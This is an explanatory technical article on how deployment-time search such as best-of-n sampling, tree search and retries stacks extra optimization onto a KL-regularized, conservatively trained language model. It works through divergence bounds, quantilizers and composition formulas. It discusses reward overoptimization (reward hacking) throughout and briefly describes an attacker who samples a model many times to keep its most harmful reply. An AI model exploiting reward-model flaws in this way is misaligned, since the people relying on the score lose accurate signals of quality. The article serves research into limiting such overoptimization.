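# How search at deployment adds to the optimization of a conservatively trained AI policy

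## What a conservative policy is, and what happens to it after training

A conservative policy is a model that its developers have trained to earn a high reward while staying close to behaviour they already trust. For a language model, the trusted behaviour is usually that of the same model before reinforcement learning. Developers usually keep the model close to it by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They do this because the reward only approximates the quality they care about, and a model optimized too hard for the reward produces bad outputs that score well.

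Most developers add a second round of optimization when they deploy the model. The surrounding software may draw many answers and keep the one with the best score, search through partial answers, or retry until a test passes. The limit from training usually does not apply to this second round.

WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web, is an early and well-documented case. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, first trained GPT-3 to imitate human demonstrators. They then trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer, on about 16,000 human comparisons. Next, they used reinforcement learning (RL) to train the imitation model to give answers that the reward model scored highly, with a KL penalty at every token for moving away from the original imitation model. The penalty was meant to keep RL from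 exploiting the reward model's errors. As another way of using the same reward model, they sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers to a question, from either the imitation model or the RL model, and returned the one with the highest score.

Suppose the RL model produces a certain answer once in a thousand tries, and the reward model ranks that answer above all others. A user who receives a single sample gets that answer 0.1% of the time, while a user who receives the best of 64 samples gets it about 6.2% of the time. The KL penalty is the same in both cases, because it compares the RL model's token probabilities with the imitation model's on answers sampled one at a time during training. Choosing the best of 64 changes which answers reach the user without changing those probabilities, and the training objective has no term for this selection.

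Adding selection to RL did no visible damage here, but it improved little on selection alone. Human judges preferred the largest RL model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time, and preferred the best of 64 imitation answers to a single one 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that the combination added little because both steps optimize the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize, and because RL makes the model's answers less varied, so 64 draws explore less. They left RL out of their main systems.

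### The reference policy, the reward and the penalty

The reference policy is the trusted distribution from which departures are measured. In WebGPT, it was the imitation model. The trained policy is the model after reinforcement learning, sampled once per prompt. The deployed system is the trained policy plus any sampling, search, checking and retrying around it. The selector is the part of this system that scores or filters candidates, such as a reward model, a set of unit tests, or another language model acting as judge.

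The proxy reward is the score that a system optimizes, and the true reward is the quality that people want. The two are hard to compare at scale because measuring true reward usually means paying people for judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward rose for a while and then fell. Optimizing past that peak is called overoptimization, or reward hacking, and it occurred with both RL and best-of-n selection.

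The KL divergence of a policy π from a reference π_ref is the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the reference gives each of two answers a probability of 50% and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

For a given prompt, KL-regularized RL looks for the policy that maximizes

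average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure. The same objective appears as the standard one in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), both for training on human feedback and for training on rewards that a program can verify. It has an exact solution:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the best policy takes the reference probability of each output, multiplies it by an exponential of the reward, and rescales.

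The proof is short, and Dymetman (2026) gives a clean version in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. Taking the logarithm of the solution, solving for r(y), and substituting the result into the objective gives β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the unique best policy. The result is much older than language models. Dymetman traces the formula through statistical physics and control theory, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

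If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by one point, the solution favours the higher-scoring answer by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 55 to 1 at β = 0.25. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the single highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it happens even when the reward is perfect, because the objective in plain reward maximization has no term for variety. Training with a KL term, an early name for which was "conservative fine-tuning", prevents the collapse, but best-of-n can bring it back. With enough draws, any output that the trained policy can produce will appear among the candidates, and the selector will return the highest-scoring one, whatever β was during training.

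### Four ways to be conservative

The KL penalty is the most common of several settings a designer can choose, and the settings do not all limit the same object.

A **KL penalty** penalizes the log-ratio between the trained policy's and the reference policy's output probabilities, averaged over the trained policy's outputs. It sets no hard ceiling on any one output, so training can make a rare output much more likely with little penalty. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, for example, adds only about 0.006 nats of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that a tiny but well-aimed change can therefore alter behaviour a great deal while KL divergence stays small. In their experiments, the penalty also behaved much like stopping training early. The true reward depended on how far the policy had moved from the reference, and for a given distance the penalty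 brought no measurable gain. They add that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

**Quantilizer.** Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as an alternative to maximizing. It ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by proxy reward, then picks at random from the top fraction q. No single action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. It follows that, for any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, puts the limit at 10 times the base harm for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. So if ordinary human actions carry a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a 0.01-quantilizer based on those actions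 carries at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

The bound is weak if the base distribution is itself risky, and it covers only one choice. Two choices in a row, each from the top tenth, can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, built three simulated tasks with a misleading proxy reward: a car in a valley, a hopping robot and a pinball table. RL agents gamed the proxy in all three, and quantilizers got more true reward than the RL agents did. But only the strictest quantilizer on the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations, and on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

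A **pessimistic** system scores each option by a cautious lower estimate of its value. One simple version trains several reward models and subtracts a margin that grows with their disagreement. Because the limit applies to the score, the policy can move any distance from the reference wherever the score is high and the uncertainty is small. Carey shows that pessimism is closely related to quantilizing. In Carey's setup, the true reward is the sum of a part the agent can see and a hidden part that averages no worse than −k under human demonstrations. If the hidden part can only subtract from the visible reward, the strategy with the best worst case is a quantilizer, and its guaranteed performance is its expected visible reward minus k/q. A smaller q increases the expected visible reward but also the possible hidden loss. If the hidden part is unbounded in both directions, imitation is the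 only strategy with a performance guarantee.

An **impact penalty** subtracts from the reward a measure of how much an action changes the world, compared with some baseline such as doing nothing. It limits consequences, so a trading program could behave very differently from human traders without being penalized, as long as its trades left the market much as it was. It would be penalized heavily for an ordinary-looking order that set off a crash. The weak point is the measure, since somebody has to decide which changes count and predict them before the action.

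These differences matter once search begins. A penalty for uncertainty or impact is part of the score, so a designer can keep it at deployment by building it into the selector. If the selector uses the plain proxy reward instead, the search favors options that training had marked down. A KL penalty or a density cap applies to the policy's distribution, and selection changes that distribution even when the selector uses the same reward as training.

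### What search adds after training

Developers rarely serve the trained policy as it stands, as Balashankar, Sun and colleagues observe in *InfAlign* (2025). The main procedures they put around it are these:

- Best-of-n draws n complete answers and returns the one that the selector scores highest.
- Tree search builds an answer or a plan in steps, scores several possible continuations at each step, and spends its effort on the promising branches.
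- Repeated attempts discard an answer that fails some check and draw another, until one passes or the budget runs out. Korbak and colleagues describe the simplest form, a filter that throws away unacceptable samples.
- Long reasoning lets the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, and in those steps it can try an approach, find a mistake and go back.

Long reasoning is a partial exception because the trained policy produces the reasoning steps itself, whereas the other procedures operate outside the policy. If a KL penalty covered those steps in training, it still gives some information about them at deployment, at least at the lengths used in training.

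Companies now sell product modes that use extra computation at deployment. The page for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists a score of 84.6% for the February 2026 version on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high thinking setting. The model versions also differ, so the mode may not explain the whole gap.

A distinction from the literature on Bayesian inference, between direct and amortized optimization, helps describe what has changed. Direct optimization works out a good response when one is needed, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of moves before each turn. Amortized optimization does the work in advance by training a network to map a situation straight to a response. Each later use of the network takes little computation, so the computation spent on training is spread over many uses. RL against a reward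 model is amortized optimization, done during training. Drawing 64 answers and ranking them with that reward model is direct optimization of the same score, done at deployment.

The two kinds of optimizer respond differently to more computation. An amortized optimizer can go only as far as its training generalizes, and once training ends, its behaviour on a given prompt has a fixed distribution that developers can sample and study. A direct optimizer goes further the more computation it gets, and with enough computation it can produce behaviour unlike anything it did before. Deployed systems combine the two. An early example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in which a learned network proposed moves and judged positions, and a tree search chose among the moves. A language model in a best-of-n loop works the same way, since the policy proposes responses and the selector chooses one.

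Training-time conservatism limits the proposer. This limit still matters during search, because 64 draws will almost never produce an answer that the policy gives a one-in-a-trillion probability. But someone chooses the number of draws, the depth of the tree and the length of the reasoning later, and that person may not be the developer. Balashankar and colleagues include an attacker's version of best-of-n, in which a user samples a model many times and keeps the most harmful reply.

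Their framework also makes the gap easy to express. They treat any deployment procedure as a map from the trained policy to a new distribution over answers, which is the one users see. They train the policy to do well after the map is applied, but the KL term in their objective still measures the policy before the map. They justify this by saying that the term is meant to preserve the original model's skills while it learns new ones. The placement makes sense for that purpose, but a designer who relies on the KL term as a safety limit has no limit on the final distribution.

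Anyone who has to set the conservatism of such a system, or judge whether it is enough, therefore needs to know how much optimization training and search apply in total. They also need to know whether the limit should be placed on the trained policy, the search, or the final distribution of answers.

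## Measuring what best-of-n selection adds

Best-of-n is the easiest search procedure to measure, because how much it changes the output distribution depends almost entirely on n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an early account of the mathematics, measures the amount of optimization as the KL divergence between the distribution after selection and that of the policy that supplies the samples. If a developer runs best-of-64 on a model already trained with RL, the figures below give the divergence between that trained model and the deployed system, and exclude any change that training had already made.

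### The formula for n draws

Suppose that no two answers get the same score. The selector uses only the order of the scores, so we can represent each answer by its rank u, the fraction of the policy's answers that score below it. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below x only if all n draws do, which has probability xⁿ. The winner's rank therefore has density n · u^(n−1). A single draw has density 1, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n · u^(n−1). With n = 64, the best answers become about 64 times as likely, while an answer that scores above 90% of the others becomes about one-twelfth as likely.

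The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the density above, the average of log u is −1/n. The result is

KL(best-of-n ‖ policy) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible increase in an answer's probability | Chance of outscoring a single draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 times | 80% |
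| 16 | 1.84 | 16 times | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 64 times | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 times | 99.9% |

The last column is n/(n + 1), the probability that the best of n draws beats one more draw from the same policy, since each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to rank first. The selector ranks the draws, so the column doesn't measure true quality.

Beyond the first few draws, each doubling of n doubles the compute but adds only about 0.69 nats of divergence. Best-of-n also diverges slightly less than a hard cut-off does. A system that keeps drawing until it gets an answer from the top 1/64 has a divergence equal to the negative logarithm of that fraction, as OpenAI notes, or about 4.16 nats. That system is a quantilizer with q = 1/64. The divergence of best-of-64 is about a nat lower because it sometimes returns an answer from outside the top 1/64.

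### When answers repeat

For several years, researchers treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound for discrete outputs such as text.

Their simplest example is a policy that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a selector that prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only when every draw is 0, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With four draws, the two probabilities are 1/16 and 15/16, and the divergence from the original even split is

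(1/16) · log(1/8) + (15/16) · log(15/8) ≈ 0.46 nats,

where the formula gives 0.64. With 64 draws, the system returns 1 almost every time. The true divergence is then log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the formula gives 3.17. Once the best answer is practically certain to turn up, further draws change nothing, but the formula keeps growing with log n. The gap therefore has no upper limit.

How much this matters depends on how often the policy repeats itself. If the policy gives no answer a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 64 draws and no answer likelier than one in a million, that is 0.008 nats. Long free-form answers are usually far less likely than that, so the formula works well for them. But for a prompt with a short factual answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 draws in tests with a 9-billion-parameter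 Gemma model.

There is a simple way to check. Each time the system returns an answer, record the probability ε that the sampled policy gives to it, and compute

log[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) / ε].

The average of this quantity over many selected answers is never below the true divergence. For a very rare answer, it is close to log n. For an answer with ε = 0.9, it is about 0.1 nats however many draws the system makes. Beirami and colleagues also give a tighter estimate, which removes the excess of almost one nat for rare answers. It stayed above the true value in tens of thousands of random numerical trials, but they have not proved that it always does.

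The old formula can only overstate the divergence, so it is safe to use for enforcing a limit. But it puts best-of-n at a disadvantage when methods are compared, because the true divergence for a given reward may be smaller than the plotted one.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same inequality in a different way. The proof starts with continuous random numbers, for which the formula is exact, and then maps them to the scores of actual answers. Because this mapping can merge different values but cannot separate equal ones, it cannot increase the divergence, by a standard result called the data-processing inequality. If the scores are continuous, no values merge and the formula remains exact.

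The same argument gives bounds for other measures of departure. Total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, is at most 0.47 for best-of-4 and 0.92 for best-of-64. The chi-squared divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in probability, is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or about 31 for n = 64. The KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the original policy to the selected distribution, is at most n − 1 − log n, or almost 59 nats for n = 64. This bound is much larger than the one for the first direction because best-of-64 almost never returns the low-ranked answers that the policy often produces, so a limit in nats needs to specify the direction of the KL divergence.

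### The cap on any single output

Best-of-n can return an answer only if it is among the n draws. The chance of this is at most n times the chance of getting it in one draw, so selection can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the sampled policy. This bound also holds for any class of outputs, such as all answers that contain working exploit code, and for any selector, even one that an attacker controls.

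The exact distribution that Beirami and colleagues derive leads to the same cap. Best-of-n selection returns an answer y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the share that score strictly lower. The difference between the two shares is the original probability of y. Because both shares lie between 0 and 1, raising them to the nth power multiplies their difference by at most n.

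A limit on KL divergence alone gives no such protection. If an event has probability q under the reference policy and the new policy raises it to p, leaving everything else in proportion, the divergence is

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A KL limit of 5 nats alone lets an event's probability rise from one in ten million to about 35%, while best-of-64 can raise it to at most 64 in ten million. Lowering the limit to 3.17 nats, the figure for best-of-64, still allows about 23%. KL divergence is an average, so making a one-in-ten-million event certain takes only about 16 nats, and making it happen some of the time takes proportionally less.

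The optimum of the KL-penalized objective weights outputs exponentially by reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, this weighting can make an output up to about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference policy.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out the worst case, in which reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than exponential decay would allow. A policy can then give a small probability, c/t, to answers that score above some very high value t. This raises the average proxy reward by roughly c, while the KL divergence from the original model shrinks toward zero as t grows. So for any target proxy reward, some policy reaches it with almost no divergence and no more true reward than the original model.

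If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty keeps increasing true reward. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. They also searched adversarially for high-scoring text on one of them, Starling 7B. The best text they found was so improbable that a policy would need about 13 nats of KL divergence to produce it 1% of the time, and would gain less than 0.03 in reward. The loophole was therefore of little use against that model, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality and expect that future reward sources may have heavier tails.

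The cap of n protects well only against rare events. If 1% of a policy's answers contain a certain flaw and the selector scores those answers above the rest, best-of-64 will return a flawed answer about 47% of the time. The cap also limits how much the selector's errors can grow. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on ordinary answers, its error on answers chosen from 64 draws can be at most 0.8, because the mean squared error can grow by at most a factor of n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for best-of-n that contains this term, the typical error times √n, and constructs cases in which the loss of true reward grows at about that rate.

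### How true reward rises and falls with n

Mroueh shows that if the scores under the original policy have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy at a divergence of K nats from it can raise the average score by at most σ√(2K). The proof shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t, and this expression is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ. For best-of-64, this bound is about 2.5 standard deviations, and the actual gain with normally distributed scores is about 2.3. These are gains in the score that the selector uses, and true reward can do much worse.

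Gao and colleagues measured how much worse in 2022, in the experiments with a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. The reward models that they optimized against had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. They plotted the gain in true reward, R, against d = √KL, and found that two simple curves fitted well:

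- For best-of-n, R = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. In each curve, α describes the early gain and β how strongly further optimization reduces it. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data, where its scores stop tracking quality. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. The team chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still predicted the results well when tested up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

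The peak of the best-of-n curve follows from setting its slope, α − 2βd, to zero. True reward is highest at

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β).

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in true reward peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 draws. The gain is 0.64 with 4 draws, 0.90 with 16 and 1.00 with 147, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. In this example, the first 16 draws give nine-tenths of the maximum gain, and drawing several times more than 147 samples reduces it only slightly. The gain changes this slowly because KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of draws. The small average loss is less reassuring when a few of the newly favoured answers are very harmful, because an average can hide them.

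Later work has revised the picture of a single universal curve. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that as n grows, true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That leaves four possible patterns:

- It keeps rising.
- It rises and then falls, as Gao and colleagues observed.
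- It falls and then rises.
- It falls from the start.

The theorem assumes that true reward has an upper limit and depends on the proxy score in a fixed way. Which pattern appears depends on how the selector's errors vary with its scores. For example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant is wrong about every answer but never causes true reward to decline, because it ranks the answers correctly. A team that measures true reward at a few values of n can therefore tell whether it has passed a peak, but not whether a curve that is still rising will peak later.

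In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge best-of-n by how often its answers beat the original policy's, which is closer to how people compare models in practice. By that standard, best-of-n with a well-tuned n is statistically optimal, even with an imperfect reward model. It still suffers from reward hacking when n is too large.

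Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the results, except that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose such a rule in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true reward and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts. The highest true reward that selection could reach grew as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This curve fitted much better than one proportional to M or √M, though for the smallest reward model a curve in log M fitted almost equally well.

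Their theory explains the pattern by treating selection as a search for the largest of many normally distributed values, guided only by the comparisons. Up to a constant factor, the best possible gain is the smaller of σ√(2K) and σ√(2 log(pM)), where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL budget should therefore grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget gives up available improvement, and a larger one mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes. Ten times as many comparisons raise log(pM) by only 2.3 nats. Since p is hard to measure in a real system, the result is more useful for adjusting a budget as the data grow than for setting the initial one. The fit does not seem to depend on exact normality, since the reward distributions Aouad and colleagues inspected were visibly skewed.

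### Why nats do not compare across methods

A nat of training and a nat of selection are not equal amounts of optimization, even though the two curves share a unit. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same improvement or the same decline. The divergence of best-of-n grows with log n, while the divergence of a policy trained without a KL penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

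A policy can change in many ways that don't affect the reward, such as favouring one synonym over another, but that still add to its KL divergence. Best-of-n selection introduces few such changes because it only reweights answers by the rank of their scores. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward rather than KL, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Proxy reward may therefore be the better common scale when both stages use the same selector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, repeats the finding for PPO, the RL algorithm that Gao and colleagues used.

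The mismatch seems to come from how training reaches its policy, since the ideal solution of the KL-penalized objective does not show it. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) summarizes earlier proofs that best-of-n and this ideal solution become equivalent in the limit. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) develops the connection further and treats the best-of-n formula as an upper bound, in line with the correction. Aouad and colleagues also tested the ideal solution directly, without training a policy, by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. They found the same dependence on data as for best-of-n. A real training run may therefore add many nats of KL that its objective does not require. Its reported KL is a poor guide to how hard it has pushed on the reward, which complicates setting one total budget for training and search.

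KL divergence, measured in nats, can be a poor guide to overoptimization even within one method. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training that encourages varied output instead of penalizing divergence from the reference policy. The divergence grew steadily without an immediate collapse for Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimized at similar KL values. Gao and colleagues had found more regular behaviour in their own setting, where policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same divergence. A KL budget that worked for one model is therefore a starting point for another and needs to be tested again.

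The finding that the KL penalty acts like early stopping is also disputed. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised only the proxy reward at a given divergence, so they set it to zero in all their other RL experiments. The textbook states that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, though it may require more training steps. The 2022 result is a direct measurement, but it comes from one experimental setting.

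Changes to a prompt are even harder to place on this scale. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that limiting a prompt's length does not usefully limit how far the model's behaviour can move. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one of a judge model's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. Wahi argues that distance alone cannot rank methods by their exposure to reward hacking, because a small change may be enough to exploit a flaw in the scorer, while a large one may produce behaviour that the scorer rates accurately.

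## How training and selection combine

Suppose training leaves a policy 2 nats from its reference, and the deployed system then returns the best of 64 samples, which puts it 3.17 nats from the trained policy. If the selector uses the same reward as training, the deployed system can be almost twice as far from the reference as the 5.17 nats you get by adding the two figures.

### The composition formula

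Call the reference policy π_ref, the trained policy π, and the distribution of the deployed system's answers π_sys. For any answer, the log-ratio between the system and the reference splits in two:

log(π_sys / π_ref) = log(π_sys / π) + log(π / π_ref).

If we average each term over the answers that the system returns, the left side becomes the KL divergence of the whole system from the reference, and the first term on the right becomes the divergence that selection adds. The last term becomes the average of log(π / π_ref) over those returned answers. It differs from the training divergence, which averages the same log ratio over everything the trained policy produces.

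If training reached the ideal solution of the KL-penalized objective, log(π / π_ref) equals r/β − log Z for every answer. The constant log Z is the same in both averages, so they differ only by the change in mean reward divided by β. The result is

KL(π_sys ‖ π_ref) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_sys ‖ π) + (rise in mean r from selection) / β.

The last part, the cross term, is positive because selecting for r raises its mean. The total therefore exceeds the sum of the two divergences. Training increased the probability of high-reward answers the most, and selection then returns mostly those answers.

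The formula above follows from standard results. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the identity that links mean reward, the divergence from the reference and the divergence from the ideal solution. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses a three-policy version to analyse a training algorithm, and the formula is that version with the deployed system as one of the three policies. The numerical examples below are calculations for idealized policies, not measurements.

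Training rarely reaches the ideal solution, but the first equation holds for any trained policy, so a team can measure the total without knowing β. For each answer the system returns, the team subtracts the log-probability under the reference from the log-probability under the trained policy. It then averages these differences and adds the divergence due to selection, which Beirami and colleagues proved is at most log n − (n − 1)/n.

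### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy's answers have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β = 0.5. The ideal trained policy weights each answer by exp(2r), which raises the mean score to 2 without changing the spread. This puts the trained policy 2²/2 = 2 nats from the reference. Best-of-64 adds 3.17 nats and raises the mean by another 2.34. The cross term is therefore 2.34/0.5, or about 4.7 nats, and the whole system is about 9.9 nats from the reference.

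Best-of-n applied to the reference policy would need 80,000 to 90,000 draws to reach the same mean score of 4.34. In this example, each of the 64 draws from the trained policy replaces more than a thousand draws from the reference.

The combined system's total divergence is close to the minimum needed to reach a mean of 4.34, which by Mroueh's bound is 4.34²/2, or about 9.4 nats. The total is large because this minimum grows with the square of the shift in the mean, and the square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares.

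The same calculation gives the total divergence, in nats, for other settings:

| | Single sample | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| β = 1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| β = 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| β = 0.25 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 20.5 |

Going from one sample to 64 adds 3.2 nats to the reference policy, 5.5 nats to a policy trained at β = 1, and about 12.5 nats to one trained at β = 0.25. Whoever sets n therefore needs to know how the model was trained. β in the table is measured in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy, so a team whose reward has a standard deviation of 3 should divide its β by 3 before using the table.

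Underestimating the total optimization can hide overoptimization. On the invented best-of-n curve from the previous section, true reward peaks at 4 nats with a gain of 1.00. A team that believes its system is at 5.17 nats would expect a gain of 0.98, just below the peak, but if the system is actually at 9.9 nats, the gain is about 0.68.

### Repeated tilts and multiplied caps

Exponential weighting by reward is also called tilting. Tilting by exp(r/β₁) and then by exp(r/β₂) is the same as tilting once by exp(r · (1/β₁ + 1/β₂)), so the values of 1/β add. Two stages at β = 0.5 are equivalent to one at β = 0.25. In the normal example, doubling the tilt in this way moves the mean from 2 to 4 and quadruples the divergence from 2 nats to 8.

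Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, prove a version of this rule for two rewards. They train a model first for helpfulness and then for safety, measuring the second KL penalty from the result of the first stage. The ideal outcome is the same as if they had trained once on a weighted sum of the two rewards, regardless of the order of the stages. The proof works only for the KL divergence in its usual direction, from the trained policy to the reference.

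Mixing policies has a different effect from stacking them. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) combines separately trained policies by raising each policy's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. If the weights sum to one, mixing averages the tilts, so mixing two policies trained on the same reward at β = 0.5 still gives a policy at β = 0.5.

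When best-of-n selection is applied in successive rounds, the values of n multiply. *BOND* (2024), a method for training a model to imitate best-of-n selection, relies on the fact that best-of-n applied to a best-of-n distribution is best-of-n² on the original. If a model has learned to imitate best-of-8 perfectly, a system that picks the best of eight answers from it behaves like best-of-64 on the original model. Each stage alone produces a KL divergence of 1.20 nats, but the two together produce 3.17 nats. The cross term is the amount by which this total exceeds the sum of the two stages, about 0.77 nats. BOND repeats its training step against a moving anchor, with a small n each time. Ten perfect rounds with n = 2 would amount to best-of-1,024, and selecting the best of 64 answers from the resulting model would amount to best-of-65,536.

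Density-ratio caps also multiply. If training makes any output at most c times as likely as it is under the reference, and selection then multiplies that probability by at most n, the whole system makes the output at most c · n times as likely as under the reference. A 0.1-quantilizer has a cap of 10, so following it with best-of-64 gives a cap of 640.

With a quantilizer, the KL divergences add exactly. Every output that a 0.1-quantilizer can produce is ten times as likely as under the reference, so selection among those outputs cannot change the average of log(π / π_ref). With 64 draws, the total is log 10 + 3.17, or about 5.5 nats. An exponential tilt favours some outputs much more than others, so selection can change that average. In the earlier case of rewards between 0 and 1 with β = 0.1, 64 draws raise the cap on the probability ratio to the reference from about 22,000 to about 1.4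 million, which is too high to protect against a one-in-a-million event.

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, derive a limit on the divergence of a complete system. Their method starts from a model already trained with a KL penalty of strength β and steers it at each token toward continuations with a high predicted reward, with a second penalty of strength α. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max and the answer has T tokens, the divergence from the original fine-tuned model is at most

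(1/β + T/α) · r_max.

The bound shows that both settings matter, but it is too loose to set a useful limit on optimization. With α = 1, the value used in the experiments, and a maximum reward of 1, it allows more than 500 nats for a 500-token answer.

### When the selector uses a different score

The cross term depends on how selection changes the mean of the training reward. A selector that uses some other score may raise that mean, lower it or leave it alone. These are the results for best-of-64 in the normal example with β = 0.5:

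| Selector's score | Cross term (nats) | Total divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| A score with a correlation of 0.5 with it | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| An independent score | 0 | 5.2 |
| The exact opposite | −4.7 | 0.5 |

The simple sum of 5.2 nats is correct when the two scores are independent, for example if training rewarded politeness and the selector checks only whether code runs. When the scores are opposed, selection almost cancels training. For example, if training favoured long answers and the selector picks the shortest, the system can end up close to the reference even though it is more than 3 nats from the trained policy.

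Chakraborty and colleagues use this kind of cancellation on purpose. To get answers that score well on a new reward from a model trained on an old one, they reweight the model's answers by exp((r_new − r_old)/β). This replaces the old reward's tilt with the new one's, so the target distribution is the one that training directly on the new reward would ideally produce.

A selector can also share some of the training reward's errors. Suppose a reward is the sum of true quality and an independent error, each accounting for half of its variance. In the normal example, training raises average quality and average error by 1 each. If the selector uses the same reward, best-of-64 adds another 1.17 to both. If it uses a second reward model with equally large but unrelated errors, selection still adds 1.17 to quality but does not increase the first model's error.

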